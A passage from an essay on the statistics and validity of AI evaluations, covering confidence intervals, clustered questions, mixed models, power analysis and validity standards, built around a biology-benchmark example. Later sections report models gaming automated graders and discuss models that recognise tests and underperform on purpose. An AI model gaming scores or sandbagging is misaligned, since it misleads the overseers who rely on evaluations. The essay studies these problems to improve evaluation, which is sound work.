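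The choice of grader matters more when grading takes judgement. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. An evaluator who uses only one judge cannot reduce the variance from differences between judges by adding questions.

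A language model that usually agrees with human graders can still produce false findings. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that on five-point ratings the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people regrade a random sample and using their grades to correct the result. Suppose a language model graded the 200 biology answers, and experts who regraded 50 of them found that it had wrongly failed four and wrongly passed one. The net error is three in 50, so the correction raises the score by 6 points, to 68%. The correction itself has a standard error of 4.4 points.

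Changes to the setup moved scores by up to 28 points in the elicitation experiments. The evaluator usually picks one setup on purpose, so its effect does not average out. Messing suggests reporting both the score and how it changes under other reasonable choices.

### A simple interval, and what it estimates

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For right-or-wrong answers to independent questions, it is

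√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. In the example evaluation, that gives √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 55.3% to 68.7%. The whole interval is below 70%, so the developer might consider the matter settled.

But readers can interpret the interval only if the developer says what quantity it estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two such quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do across the wider set of similar questions.

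The difference changes the arithmetic. Let B be the variance between questions, W the average variance between runs on the same question, R the number of runs and N the number of questions. The variance of the score is then

(B + W/R) / N for generalised accuracy

W / (R × N) for benchmark accuracy

The second formula omits B because a repeat of the test would use the same questions. The developer ran each question once, so it knows that B and W add up to 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236, but not how large each one is. If B were 74% of the total, as it was for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, the standard error for benchmark accuracy would be 1.7 points and the interval would be 58.6% to 65.4%.

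Evaluators who don't distinguish between uncertainty about a fixed set of problems and uncertainty about new problems can get both wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that, with 99 problems and five runs each, treating the 495 results as separate questions gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends targeting the fixed set when the benchmark itself is of interest, as when someone compares two models on the same problems, and the wider population when the problems stand in for other tasks. Generalised accuracy fits the developer's claim better, because the claim is about danger in biology and the developer would presumably have accepted another equally good set of 200 questions.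 The developer could still argue that its threshold refers to these 200 questions and report the narrow interval. An auditor would want the developer to have named the quantity before it saw the score.

Estimating generalised accuracy means treating benchmark questions as a random sample of all possible questions, although nobody draws them that way. If the people who wrote the biology benchmark avoided whole topics, no interval computed from their questions will account for the omission.

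### NIST's mixed models

AI 800-3 recommends a family of methods that other sciences already use, generalised linear mixed models. Such a model treats each answer as the outcome of the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. In a standard version,

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − dⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that model i answers question j correctly, aᵢ is the model's ability and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed value for each model's ability but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. A model with an ability of 0.49 has a 62% chance on a question of average difficulty, 38% on one that is a unit harder and 82% on one that is a unit easier. Averaging these chances over the whole bell curve gives the model's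 generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues compared the mixed model with simple averages on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models. The language models' results came from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages).

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
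|---|---|---|
| Simple average with the usual standard error | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average that uses several runs per question | Valid and narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The methods gave nearly the same estimated scores, and the gain was in precision. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

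The mixed model also separates variation within each question from variation between questions, which an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logical fallacy questions, but on the table puzzles their results varied less within each question and more between questions. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would therefore gain more from new questions on the table set, and more from repeated runs on the fallacy set. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, a mismatch that might help an evaluator find faulty questions or labels.

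The extra precision depends on the assumptions, such as that difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST says evaluators can partly check these assumptions. Only the simulations could show whether the intervals contained the true generalised accuracy, because nobody knows that figure for a real model. Arawjo adds that the report deals only with right-or-wrong scores, and that Keller and colleagues themselves see limited use for standard methods on very small benchmarks.

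The developer in the example evaluation could not estimate each question's difficulty from one model and one run, but it could instead add a random effect for each of the 20 groups. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses this kind of model for yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with a random effect for each paper because a confusing paper may affect every answer about it.

### Allowing for related questions

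The simple interval treats the 200 biology questions as independent, but they come in 20 groups of 10. If a model handles one laboratory technique badly, it may get most of the group about it wrong, so ten related questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. At a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 200 questions are worth about 71 independent ones. The standard error grows from 3.4 to 5.7 points, and the 95% interval becomes 50.7% to 73.3%. It now includes the threshold, and the developer can no longer rule out that the model's generalised accuracy is 70% or more.

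The one-sided 95% upper limit is 71.4%, which is also above the threshold. The developer might argue for using this less demanding limit because only the upper end matters to its claim.

The correlation varies a great deal in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. The table applies both values to the example evaluation.

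| Correlation within groups | 95% interval | Includes 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent questions) | 55.3–68.7% | No |
| 0.037 (Qiu's programming tasks) | 54.2–69.8% | No |
| 0.2 (the example evaluation) | 50.7–73.3% | Yes |
| 0.74 (Qiu's mathematics templates) | 43.4–80.6% | Yes |

The answer changes at a correlation of about 0.05, so a developer that simply ignores the groups is making a strong assumption.

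Evaluators can also compute a clustered standard error from the data, without choosing a value for the correlation. The method adds up how much the scores for each pair of answers in the same group vary together around the average. When Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the unclustered one on one reading test but only 1.10 times on another.

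Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a similar method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals covered the true score 93% of the time with 20 groups of five problems, and 85% with ten groups of ten. They never covered it when all 40 programming tasks in a test came from one project, because a single group gives no information about differences between groups. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other data and used it to widen the simple interval, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. The developer could do the same if results from other models on the biology benchmark were available. The result would be approximate, because the correlation differed considerably between the systems Qiu studied.

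### The argument over small benchmarks

Most of these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended this approach in 2024 and considered more elaborate methods mostly unnecessary.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialised benchmarks are too small for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated thousands of test results from known accuracies and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the method gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never makes mistakes. Intervals based on clustered standard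 errors also had poor coverage on small datasets.

For a single score on independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that does not shrink to zero width when the score is 0% or 100%. For 124 correct answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 55.1% to 68.4%. In the example evaluation, the choice of formula matters much less than allowing for the groups. Switching to the Wilson formula moves each end of the simple interval by at most 0.3 points, while allowing for the groups moved each end by about 4.5 points.

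The problem is worse with fewer questions or more extreme scores. Bowyer and colleagues' 92.5% coverage is an average over true accuracies from 0 to 100%, and the bell curve fits worst near 0 and 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar coverage for accuracies of 50% to 70%, but with fewer than 50 questions.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the test, and update it with the results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, offers a Bayesian version of the mixed model that can be used even with fewer than 20 results. It estimates all the groups together and pulls the estimate for a group with little data towards the rest. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies Bayesian intervals to repeated answers and lets the evaluator keep sampling until the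 interval narrows to a width chosen in advance.

Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a score alone is a poor guide near a threshold, since hardly anyone would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the model is above the threshold, which an ordinary confidence interval does not. With a flat prior and a bell-curve approximation, the generalised accuracy in the example evaluation has about a 1% chance of being at least 70% if the questions are independent, and about an 8% chance if they correlate at 0.2. Whoever set the threshold would have to decide whether 8% is low enough.

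Bayesian intervals are not always better. In their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues gave their Bayesian methods an advantage by generating the data from the same distributions the methods assumed, but the methods held up fairly well when the team varied those assumptions. Arawjo later tested many methods on 15 to 100 questions. For comparing two models on the same right-or-wrong questions, an older non-Bayesian formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' method. With fewer than 100 questions, Arawjo also strongly advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Bowyer and colleagues had also found it unreliable.

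Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* all support the Wilson interval for one score on independent questions, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. There is less agreement about small benchmarks with few groups. This is a problem because many tests of dangerous abilities are likely to be small and have few groups.

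### Comparing two models

Suppose a newer model answers 134 of the 200 biology questions correctly, or 67%. Its simple interval runs from 60.5% to 73.5% and overlaps most of the older model's. *Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap, but that rule can miss real differences.

A paired comparison looks at the two models' answers question by question. Suppose both were right or both were wrong on 180 questions, only the newer model was right on 15, and only the older one was right on five. The difference is still 5 points. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% interval from −4.4 to 14.4. With pairing, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because both models find many of the same questions easy or hard, and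 that shared difficulty cancels out. (Both calculations ignore the groups, so the evaluator should also compute a clustered version from the differences.)

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for estimating a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, after pairing their results question by question, random variation between runs usually exceeded the remaining variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing alone or averaging over runs alone reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

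### How many questions are enough

Power analysis works out, before the test, how likely it is to detect a difference of a given size. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same independent questions is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (V + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂) / D²

where D is the smallest difference worth detecting, V is the variance of the true differences between questions, W₁ and W₂ are the models' variances between runs, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With V at 1/9 and no variation between runs, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions.

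The same reasoning applies to a fixed threshold. If a model's true score is 62%, an evaluator needs about 289 independent questions for an 80% chance that the 95% interval will fall entirely below a 70% threshold. With 200 independent questions, the chance is 64%. If those 200 questions come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the chance drops to 29%, so the developer could have known before running the test that it would probably be inconclusive.

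To solve the problem, the developer needs new groups, not just more questions in the existing 20. Even with unlimited questions in those 20 groups, the standard error could not fall below 4.9 points, and a score of 62% would have an interval reaching 71.5%. About 81 groups of 10 questions would restore the 80% chance.

### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes how the score would vary if the evaluator repeated the same procedure. It doesn't account for a weak prompt, because every repetition would use the same prompt. The tuned setup scored 72% on the 50 held-out items, which is above the top of the simple interval around 62%, although the 72% also has a wide interval.

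If leaked answers inflated the score, the interval would be centred on the inflated figure. The interval also does not show whether the questions measure the right thing. If the claim depends only on the practical laboratory questions, the uncertainty in the overall 62% is not relevant to it. Messing likewise separates the error that statistical models can estimate from the question of whether a test covers the construct it is meant to measure, which needs outside evidence.

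More data can make a score affected by these mistakes look more convincing. With 20,000 independent questions, the interval around 62% would run from 61.3% to 62.7%, however badly the developer had prompted the model. It is more informative to report results from other setups and on new questions separately. Widening the interval would be a poor remedy, because weak elicitation and contamination each tend to push the score in one direction.

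### Principle, procedure and setting

Evaluators should ask how much a score would change if they repeated the test with differences that don't matter to the claim. These include new runs and, where marking takes judgement, other competent graders. They also include other questions if the claim is about a model's ability in biology generally, but not if it is about a fixed benchmark.

The procedures include simple and clustered standard errors, Wilson intervals, mixed models, Bayesian methods, paired comparisons and power analysis. An evaluator can replace one with another that suits the data and estimates the same quantity. For example, a paired comparison needs two models, and a clustered standard error is of little use with only two groups.

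The 95% level, the 80% power, the number of runs, the prior and the software are settings, but the correlation of 0.2 is a property of the questions and the model that the developer has to estimate. Choosing a convenient value such as 0.03 instead would bring the interval back below the threshold without any new evidence that the model is safe.

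## Whether the principles outlast changes in the technology

The Wilson interval dates from 1927, and an evaluator can still apply it to the 62% score. In the same year, the psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the problem of validity is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure" (quoted in Shaw and Crisp, 2011, *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*). These two examples prove little about whether principles last, because few people quote the ideas that fell out of use.

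A principle should meet three conditions to count as lasting. Other fields should have used it for decades while their own technology changed. It should apply to kinds of tests its inventors never considered. And when an unforeseen failure occurs, it should help evaluators classify the failure and decide what evidence to look for. It is easy to claim wrongly that a principle meets this last condition, since people can usually fit a new failure into an old category afterward.

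### Psychological testing since 1954

The American Psychological Association issued technical recommendations for tests in 1954, and two education bodies followed in 1955. These grew into the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which has three publishers, including the American Educational Research Association (AERA). AERA's briefing *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing* counts six editions up to 2014, treating the 1954 and 1955 documents as the first.

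Kelley's question survived all six, but psychologists changed their minds about what answers it.

| Period | What psychologists meant by validity |
|---|---|
| Before 1950 | How well scores match an outside measure |
| 1966 edition | Three types: criterion, content and construct validity |
| 1974 edition | Four types, each for a different kind of inference |
| 1985 edition | Familiar categories, with a warning that they are not distinct types |
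| 1999 edition | One concept, with five sources of evidence |

The earliest view of validity was the easiest to apply. In 1946 J. P. Guilford wrote that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". By that rule, a biology benchmark whose scores rose with model size would be a valid test of model size. The rule also gave no way to check whether the measure used for comparison was any good.

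The three types of validity solved some of these problems but created others. Drawing on 20 years of teaching measurement to nursing and education students, Goodwin (2002) reports in *Changing Conceptions of Measurement Validity* that teachers often got bogged down in sorting studies into types. The scheme also encouraged the mistaken view that validity is a property of the test itself, regardless of how its scores are used.

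The 1999 edition replaced the types with five sources of evidence: the test's content, its internal structure, the relation of scores to other variables, the consequences of testing, and how people arrive at their answers ("response processes"). It also widened the definition of a construct from things that nobody can observe directly to any characteristic a test is meant to measure. The number of standards grew from 180 to 264.

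These revisions changed more than procedure. An auditor who applied Guilford's rule would have approved tests that an auditor using the 1999 edition should reject. The answer accepted in 1946 had been replaced, although the question was still the same.

The 2014 edition of the testing standards dealt with new types of tests and new uses of existing ones, according to AERA's *New Revision of Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing Just Released* (2014). A further revision is under way, and AERA and NCME, a council of measurement specialists, have asked their members to comment on it. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted standards on technology-based testing, AI and automation.

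### Measurement uncertainty since 1993

Physical measurement offers a steadier example. Laboratories once disagreed about how to combine random and systematic errors, which made their results hard to compare. In 1993 ISO and six other international organisations published the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* to settle the matter. The Guide has laboratories express every source of doubt as a standard deviation, whether it comes from repeated readings or from other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's certificate. If the sources are independent, they combine as

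u(y)² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u(xᵢ)²

where y is the result, f is the formula that produces it from the inputs xᵢ, and u is the standard uncertainty of each quantity. The net weight of a bag of coffee is the gross weight minus the tare, so each derivative has size 1. If the gross weight is uncertain by 0.4 g and the tare by 0.3 g, the net weight is uncertain by √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 g.

Later editions, in 1995 and 2008, made only minor corrections. But the formula is an approximation that can fail when the result does not change in proportion to its inputs. A 2008 supplement therefore added simulation, in which the laboratory draws many possible values for each input, recalculates the result each time and measures how widely the results vary. In 2014 the committee in charge circulated a full revision that relied more on Bayesian statistics. Laboratories objected so strongly that the committee dropped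 it. The committee later published new parts alongside the old text.

Over three decades, the question stayed the same while the number of procedures grew. AI evaluators have already borrowed from this tradition, though imperfectly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST's draft draws on the agency's Technical Note 1900, a simplified guide to measurement uncertainty. The Guide has a laboratory specify the quantity it is measuring before it works out the uncertainty, but AI evaluators often skip that step. For example, they may not say whether a score of 62% refers to the 200 questions asked or to biology questions in general.

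Both documents are well known because they lasted, so they can't show how often guidance of this kind lasts. They also had standing committees to revise them. Joint editions of the testing standards came out 8 to 15 years apart, and at that pace AI evaluators would have to work out a great deal for themselves.

### From question sets to agents

An agent that repairs software or books flights leaves behind changed files or records, which are harder to score than a multiple-choice answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the old question of whether a benchmark is valid into two. "Task validity" means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. "Outcome validity" means that the scoring reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

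The team turned these conditions, plus rules for reporting, into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. For example, an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, because those tasks were deliberately impossible and the scoring counted an unchanged database as a success.

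The errors made some scores too high and others too low. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the rate of correct answers by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but not their arrangement. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, understated one agent's performance in its browser section by 28 points because websites it relied on had changed since its release, breaking 13 of the section's 46 tasks.

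*Automating ML for Science* (2026) later applied the checklist to another kind of test, in which agents try to improve on published machine learning results in science, with no leaderboard. The paper reports that the criteria "still apply" and that the checklist exposed a gap in its own work, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. This was a self-assessment, however, so an outsider might have found more gaps.

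Validity transfers to agents fairly directly, but reliability is harder to transfer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew four properties from how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and limits on the harm that failures cause. They built 12 measures of these properties and tested 15 models on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of tasks that need web browsing and several steps of reasoning.

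For consistency, they ran each task five times and averaged

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Suppose two models both score 62% in biology. One answers the same 124 questions correctly on every run, and its consistency is 1. The other has a 62% chance on every question, and its true consistency is only 0.24², or about 0.06. A buyer would want to know which model they were getting, but the average score does not distinguish them. (With five runs per task, the formula would on average give the second model about 0.25, because chance produces some streaks. The measure therefore flatters inconsistent models.)

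Accuracy rose over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled technical faults well but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so results might differ for other tasks or scaffolds.

None of this requires a new principle, but it changes how the old ones apply. An evaluator measuring a model's ability treats variation between runs as noise and averages it out, but a customer whose agent issues refunds cares about that variation. Similarly, elicitation searches for the best prompt, while a robustness test covers the prompts that ordinary users might write. The evaluator should choose between these approaches based on the claim being tested.

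Princeton University's comment presents the four properties as fundamental because several industries arrived at them independently. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, although the industries developed their own rules, the same research group sorted those rules under four headings. Another group might have chosen three or six.

### From benchmarks to trials with people

Human uplift studies resemble a question set less than agent tests do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers uplift studies that give some randomly chosen participants access to an AI system and compare them with the rest. It takes four principles from a 2002 textbook on experiments in general by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, adds a fifth on transparency, and derives 33 guidelines from the five.

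Most of the questions about a benchmark have a counterpart in such a trial.

| | Biology benchmark | Trial with novices |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Do the questions cover dangerous laboratory work? | Does the harmless stand-in task need the same skills? |
| Elicitation | Did the evaluator find good prompts and tools? | Did participants know how to use the model well? |
| Contamination | Had the model seen the answers? | Did the comparison group use AI anyway? |
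| Uncertainty | Would other questions change the score? | Would other people change the result? |

The match is loosest for contamination, because the word covers two errors with opposite effects. Leaked answers usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, but the model looks safer than it is when some of the comparison group has access to a similar one. Suppose 40% of novices with the model complete a harmless laboratory task and 25% of the comparison group do, so the model appears to add 15 percentage points. If 30% of the comparison group secretly used a similar model and got the same benefit, the measured gap is only 70% of the real one, so the real gap is 15/0.7, or about 21 points.

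Unlike the benchmark, the trial also raises the question of whether access to the model caused the difference, which Shadish, Cook and Campbell call internal validity. People who chose to use AI might have been more able or more motivated to begin with, so the researchers assign access at random. Even then, a model update halfway through the study can give early and late participants different treatments. A list of principles based only on benchmarks would be incomplete because it would leave out causation.

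Some of the guidelines set specific values that could do harm if applied in the wrong place. For example, they set the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, to guard against false discoveries. But a trial would then need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, and a developer who ran a small trial could more easily report that the model gave novices no significant help. The stricter threshold suits claims that a model helps, but someone who claims that it doesn't should have to show how large an effect the trial could have missed.

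### Models that exploit the scoring

AI agents can raise their scores by finding gaps in the test. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into looking up solutions, a form of contamination, and "grader gaming", in which a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work.

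A search of past logs found successful grader gaming in at least 0.2% of runs on a software repair benchmark. On an internal version of a hacking benchmark, models gamed the grader in at least 4.8% of runs by reaching the required end state with a cruder method than the one the task was meant to test. An error of 4.8 points could easily move a model's score across a threshold.

Models may cheat on evaluations more as they improve. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. NIST's definition of cheating does not consider whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. An unintended solution spoils the measurement either way and puts models that follow the intent of the instructions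 at a disadvantage.

This failure fits fairly easily under validity. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, grader gaming violates outcome validity, because the agent is scored as succeeding when it did not. The remedy also fits the 1999 testing standards, which include evidence about response processes, gathered by examining how people reached their answers. Evaluators do the same when they read an agent's logs.

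The procedures are much less settled. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, it lets models install software packages and reach selected websites, because it found legitimate uses of the internet in its logs, such as reading documentation. It uses several language models to search the logs, and people check what they flag. It also rewrote its rules for models, some of which were too loose and others too strict. One strict rule banned looking up any further details of a software flaw, which might have stopped a model from inspecting the program's source code, a normal part of the job. CAISI doesn't think one fix will work for every benchmark, and it expects that new models may cheat in new ways.

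### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It does not affect the score if the model behaves as usual. But suppose the model in the example evaluation recognises 40% of the questions as a test of dangerous ability, and its success rate on those questions is 25 percentage points lower as a result. The model scores 62%, but it would otherwise have scored 62 + 0.4 × 25, or 72%, which is above the threshold. A confidence interval would not reveal this, because the model would underperform again on every repeat.

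Evaluation awareness resembles a problem psychologists already know in people. Goodwin's example of validity evidence about response processes is a check that people filling in a questionnaire are not just giving socially desirable answers. Evaluation awareness therefore fits under validity. It is also a problem for elicitation when a model hides an ability, and for external validity when a model behaves well in a test but differently in use.

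A model that performs below its ability whenever it detects a test also weakens the other evidence for validity, which a badly worded question does not do. Evaluators normally gain confidence when two different tests of the same ability agree, but with such a model both scores will be too low and will still agree. Making the test more realistic helps only if the model no longer detects it, and any experiment to check this is itself a test that the model may detect. Logs from real use avoid this problem, though they rarely contain the dangerous requests that the evaluator wants to study.

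For that reason evaluation awareness probably deserves its own question: what evidence suggests that the model would behave the same way if it saw no sign of a test? Listing a problem separately makes it harder to overlook, even when a broader category technically covers it. As a precedent, AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014) gives fairness a separate chapter among the foundations, next to validity and reliability. Fairness could have been placed under validity, because an unfair test often gives one group an advantage unrelated to the construct.

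### Answer keys that stronger models correct

Evaluators usually assume that they know the right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of them right. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when the physicists who supplied the problems rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

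The 98% comes from a single run, and the Wilson interval for 49 out of 50 is about 90% to nearly 100%. That interval doesn't account for errors in the answer key. If the physicists had trusted their first solutions, part of the key would have been wrong, and more runs would only have measured more precisely how often the model agreed with it.

Other physics benchmarks have the same fault on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had faculty and graduate researchers examine apparent errors on six of them. Of 308 cases, the reviewers attributed 194 to the benchmark's question or answer, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections.

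That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the corrections. For four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. The set from Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 202 questions to 116. As Ansari and colleagues acknowledge, the scores before and after therefore come from different sets of questions. Still, on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, the model scored 82.6% on 56 unaltered problems once the reviewers had worked out their own answers, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70.

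Reviewing only the failures can also mislead. Suppose experts recheck the 76 biology questions that the model got wrong and find that it was right on 20 of them. Its score rises from 62% to 144 out of 200, or 72%. If they then recheck the 124 answers marked correct and find eight that matched a wrong key, the score falls to 68%. The score is therefore above the danger threshold if the experts review only the failures, but below it if they review every answer. A model is unlikely to match a wrong key by chance when the answer is a long number, as in most of Chandra and colleagues' problems, but such matches are common in multiple choice.

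Wrong answer keys also distort measures other than accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 faulty tasks from the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, almost every agent scored better on predictability.

Errors in an answer key are scoring failures, so they fit under validity, but physical measurement offers a more useful way to handle them. A laboratory that calibrates a scale includes the uncertainty of its reference weight in the uncertainty of the result. An evaluator could likewise have experts check a random sample of the key, including questions the model got right, and report the estimated error rate with the score. This matters more as models improve, because errors in the key will account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

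### The argument that best practice expires quickly

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that rapid changes in the field can make today's best practices obsolete "within a year or two". They draw on their experience developing a widely used program for running benchmarks.

Many popular benchmarks date from when researchers trained a model on each task before testing it. Today's evaluators ask a general-purpose model to answer directly, so they have had to invent new ways of running the old tests, often without writing them down. Of the well-known benchmarks on Biderman and colleagues' timeline, only two are still commonly run the way their original papers describe.

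A model's score can depend heavily on the evaluation method. On ARC, a set of school science questions, one common prompt style has the model complete the question with the text of an answer, and another lists the options by letter. Switching from the first to the second raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. An auditor who required either style for every model would put some of them at a disadvantage.

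These examples concern procedures and settings, but the same paper also describes a problem that it presents as inherent to evaluating language models. A correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising correct answers are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions, language-model graders and human graders are ways to work around this "Key Problem", and each has its own drawbacks. These methods may become more or less popular, but evaluators will still have to show that the grading is correct.

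Biderman and colleagues' argument could be taken further, because technology can also remove the assumptions that principles depend on. Contamination is easiest to define when training ends before testing begins, but a model that kept learning from its users would have no clear cutoff date. The physics results have already weakened the assumption that the evaluator knows the answers. Elicitation became a central concern only with general-purpose models, and it might matter less if future models performed at their best whatever the prompt.

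Elicitation and contamination are therefore less certain to last than validity and uncertainty. Elicitation resembles an older distinction in psychology between what people can do at their best and what they typically do. But AI evaluators have relied on elicitation in its present form for only a few years, too short a time to show that it lasts.

### Whether a vague principle has survived

A sceptic could reply that validity lasted only because psychologists kept loosening it. Guilford's rule specified exactly what to compute, whereas the 1999 definition requires a judgement about all the evidence and theory behind an interpretation, which leaves far more room for argument. And if validity covers scoring exploits, evaluation awareness and wrong answer keys, it also covers contamination and weak elicitation, and a category that includes every possible failure can't be used to tell one kind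 from another.

The reply has some force. Classifying a new failure as a validity problem shows little, because it is hard to think of a failure that would not fit. A better test of a principle's content is whether it rules anything out. Telling evaluators to consider validity rules out almost nothing, but requiring that scoring report success only when the agent has completed the task excludes the version of τ-bench that rewarded an agent for doing nothing.

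By this test, validity has kept its content as well as its name. Psychologists broadened the definition, but they also came to reject tests that Guilford's rule would have allowed, and Zhu and colleagues' two conditions are strict enough that several leading benchmarks fail them. Narrower questions like these hold the useful content, and evaluators will have to revise them more often than the broad question. Uncertainty has kept its content more easily, because an interval that misses the true value too often is wrong under any edition of the Guide.

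The term "contamination" could lose its meaning if evaluators applied it too broadly. It has been extended from test answers leaked into training data to answers found on the web, and in both cases the model had access to the answers. If people also used the term for every point a model did not deserve, evaluators could no longer tell from it that they should search the training data or read the logs.

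## Where the principles conflict

Following one principle closely may make it harder to follow another. The developer in the example evaluation held out 50 of its 200 questions so that tuning could not inflate the reported score, which nearly doubled the score's margin of error. The developer cannot tell from a list of principles whether preventing that inflation was worth the larger margin of error.

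### Untouched questions or a narrow interval

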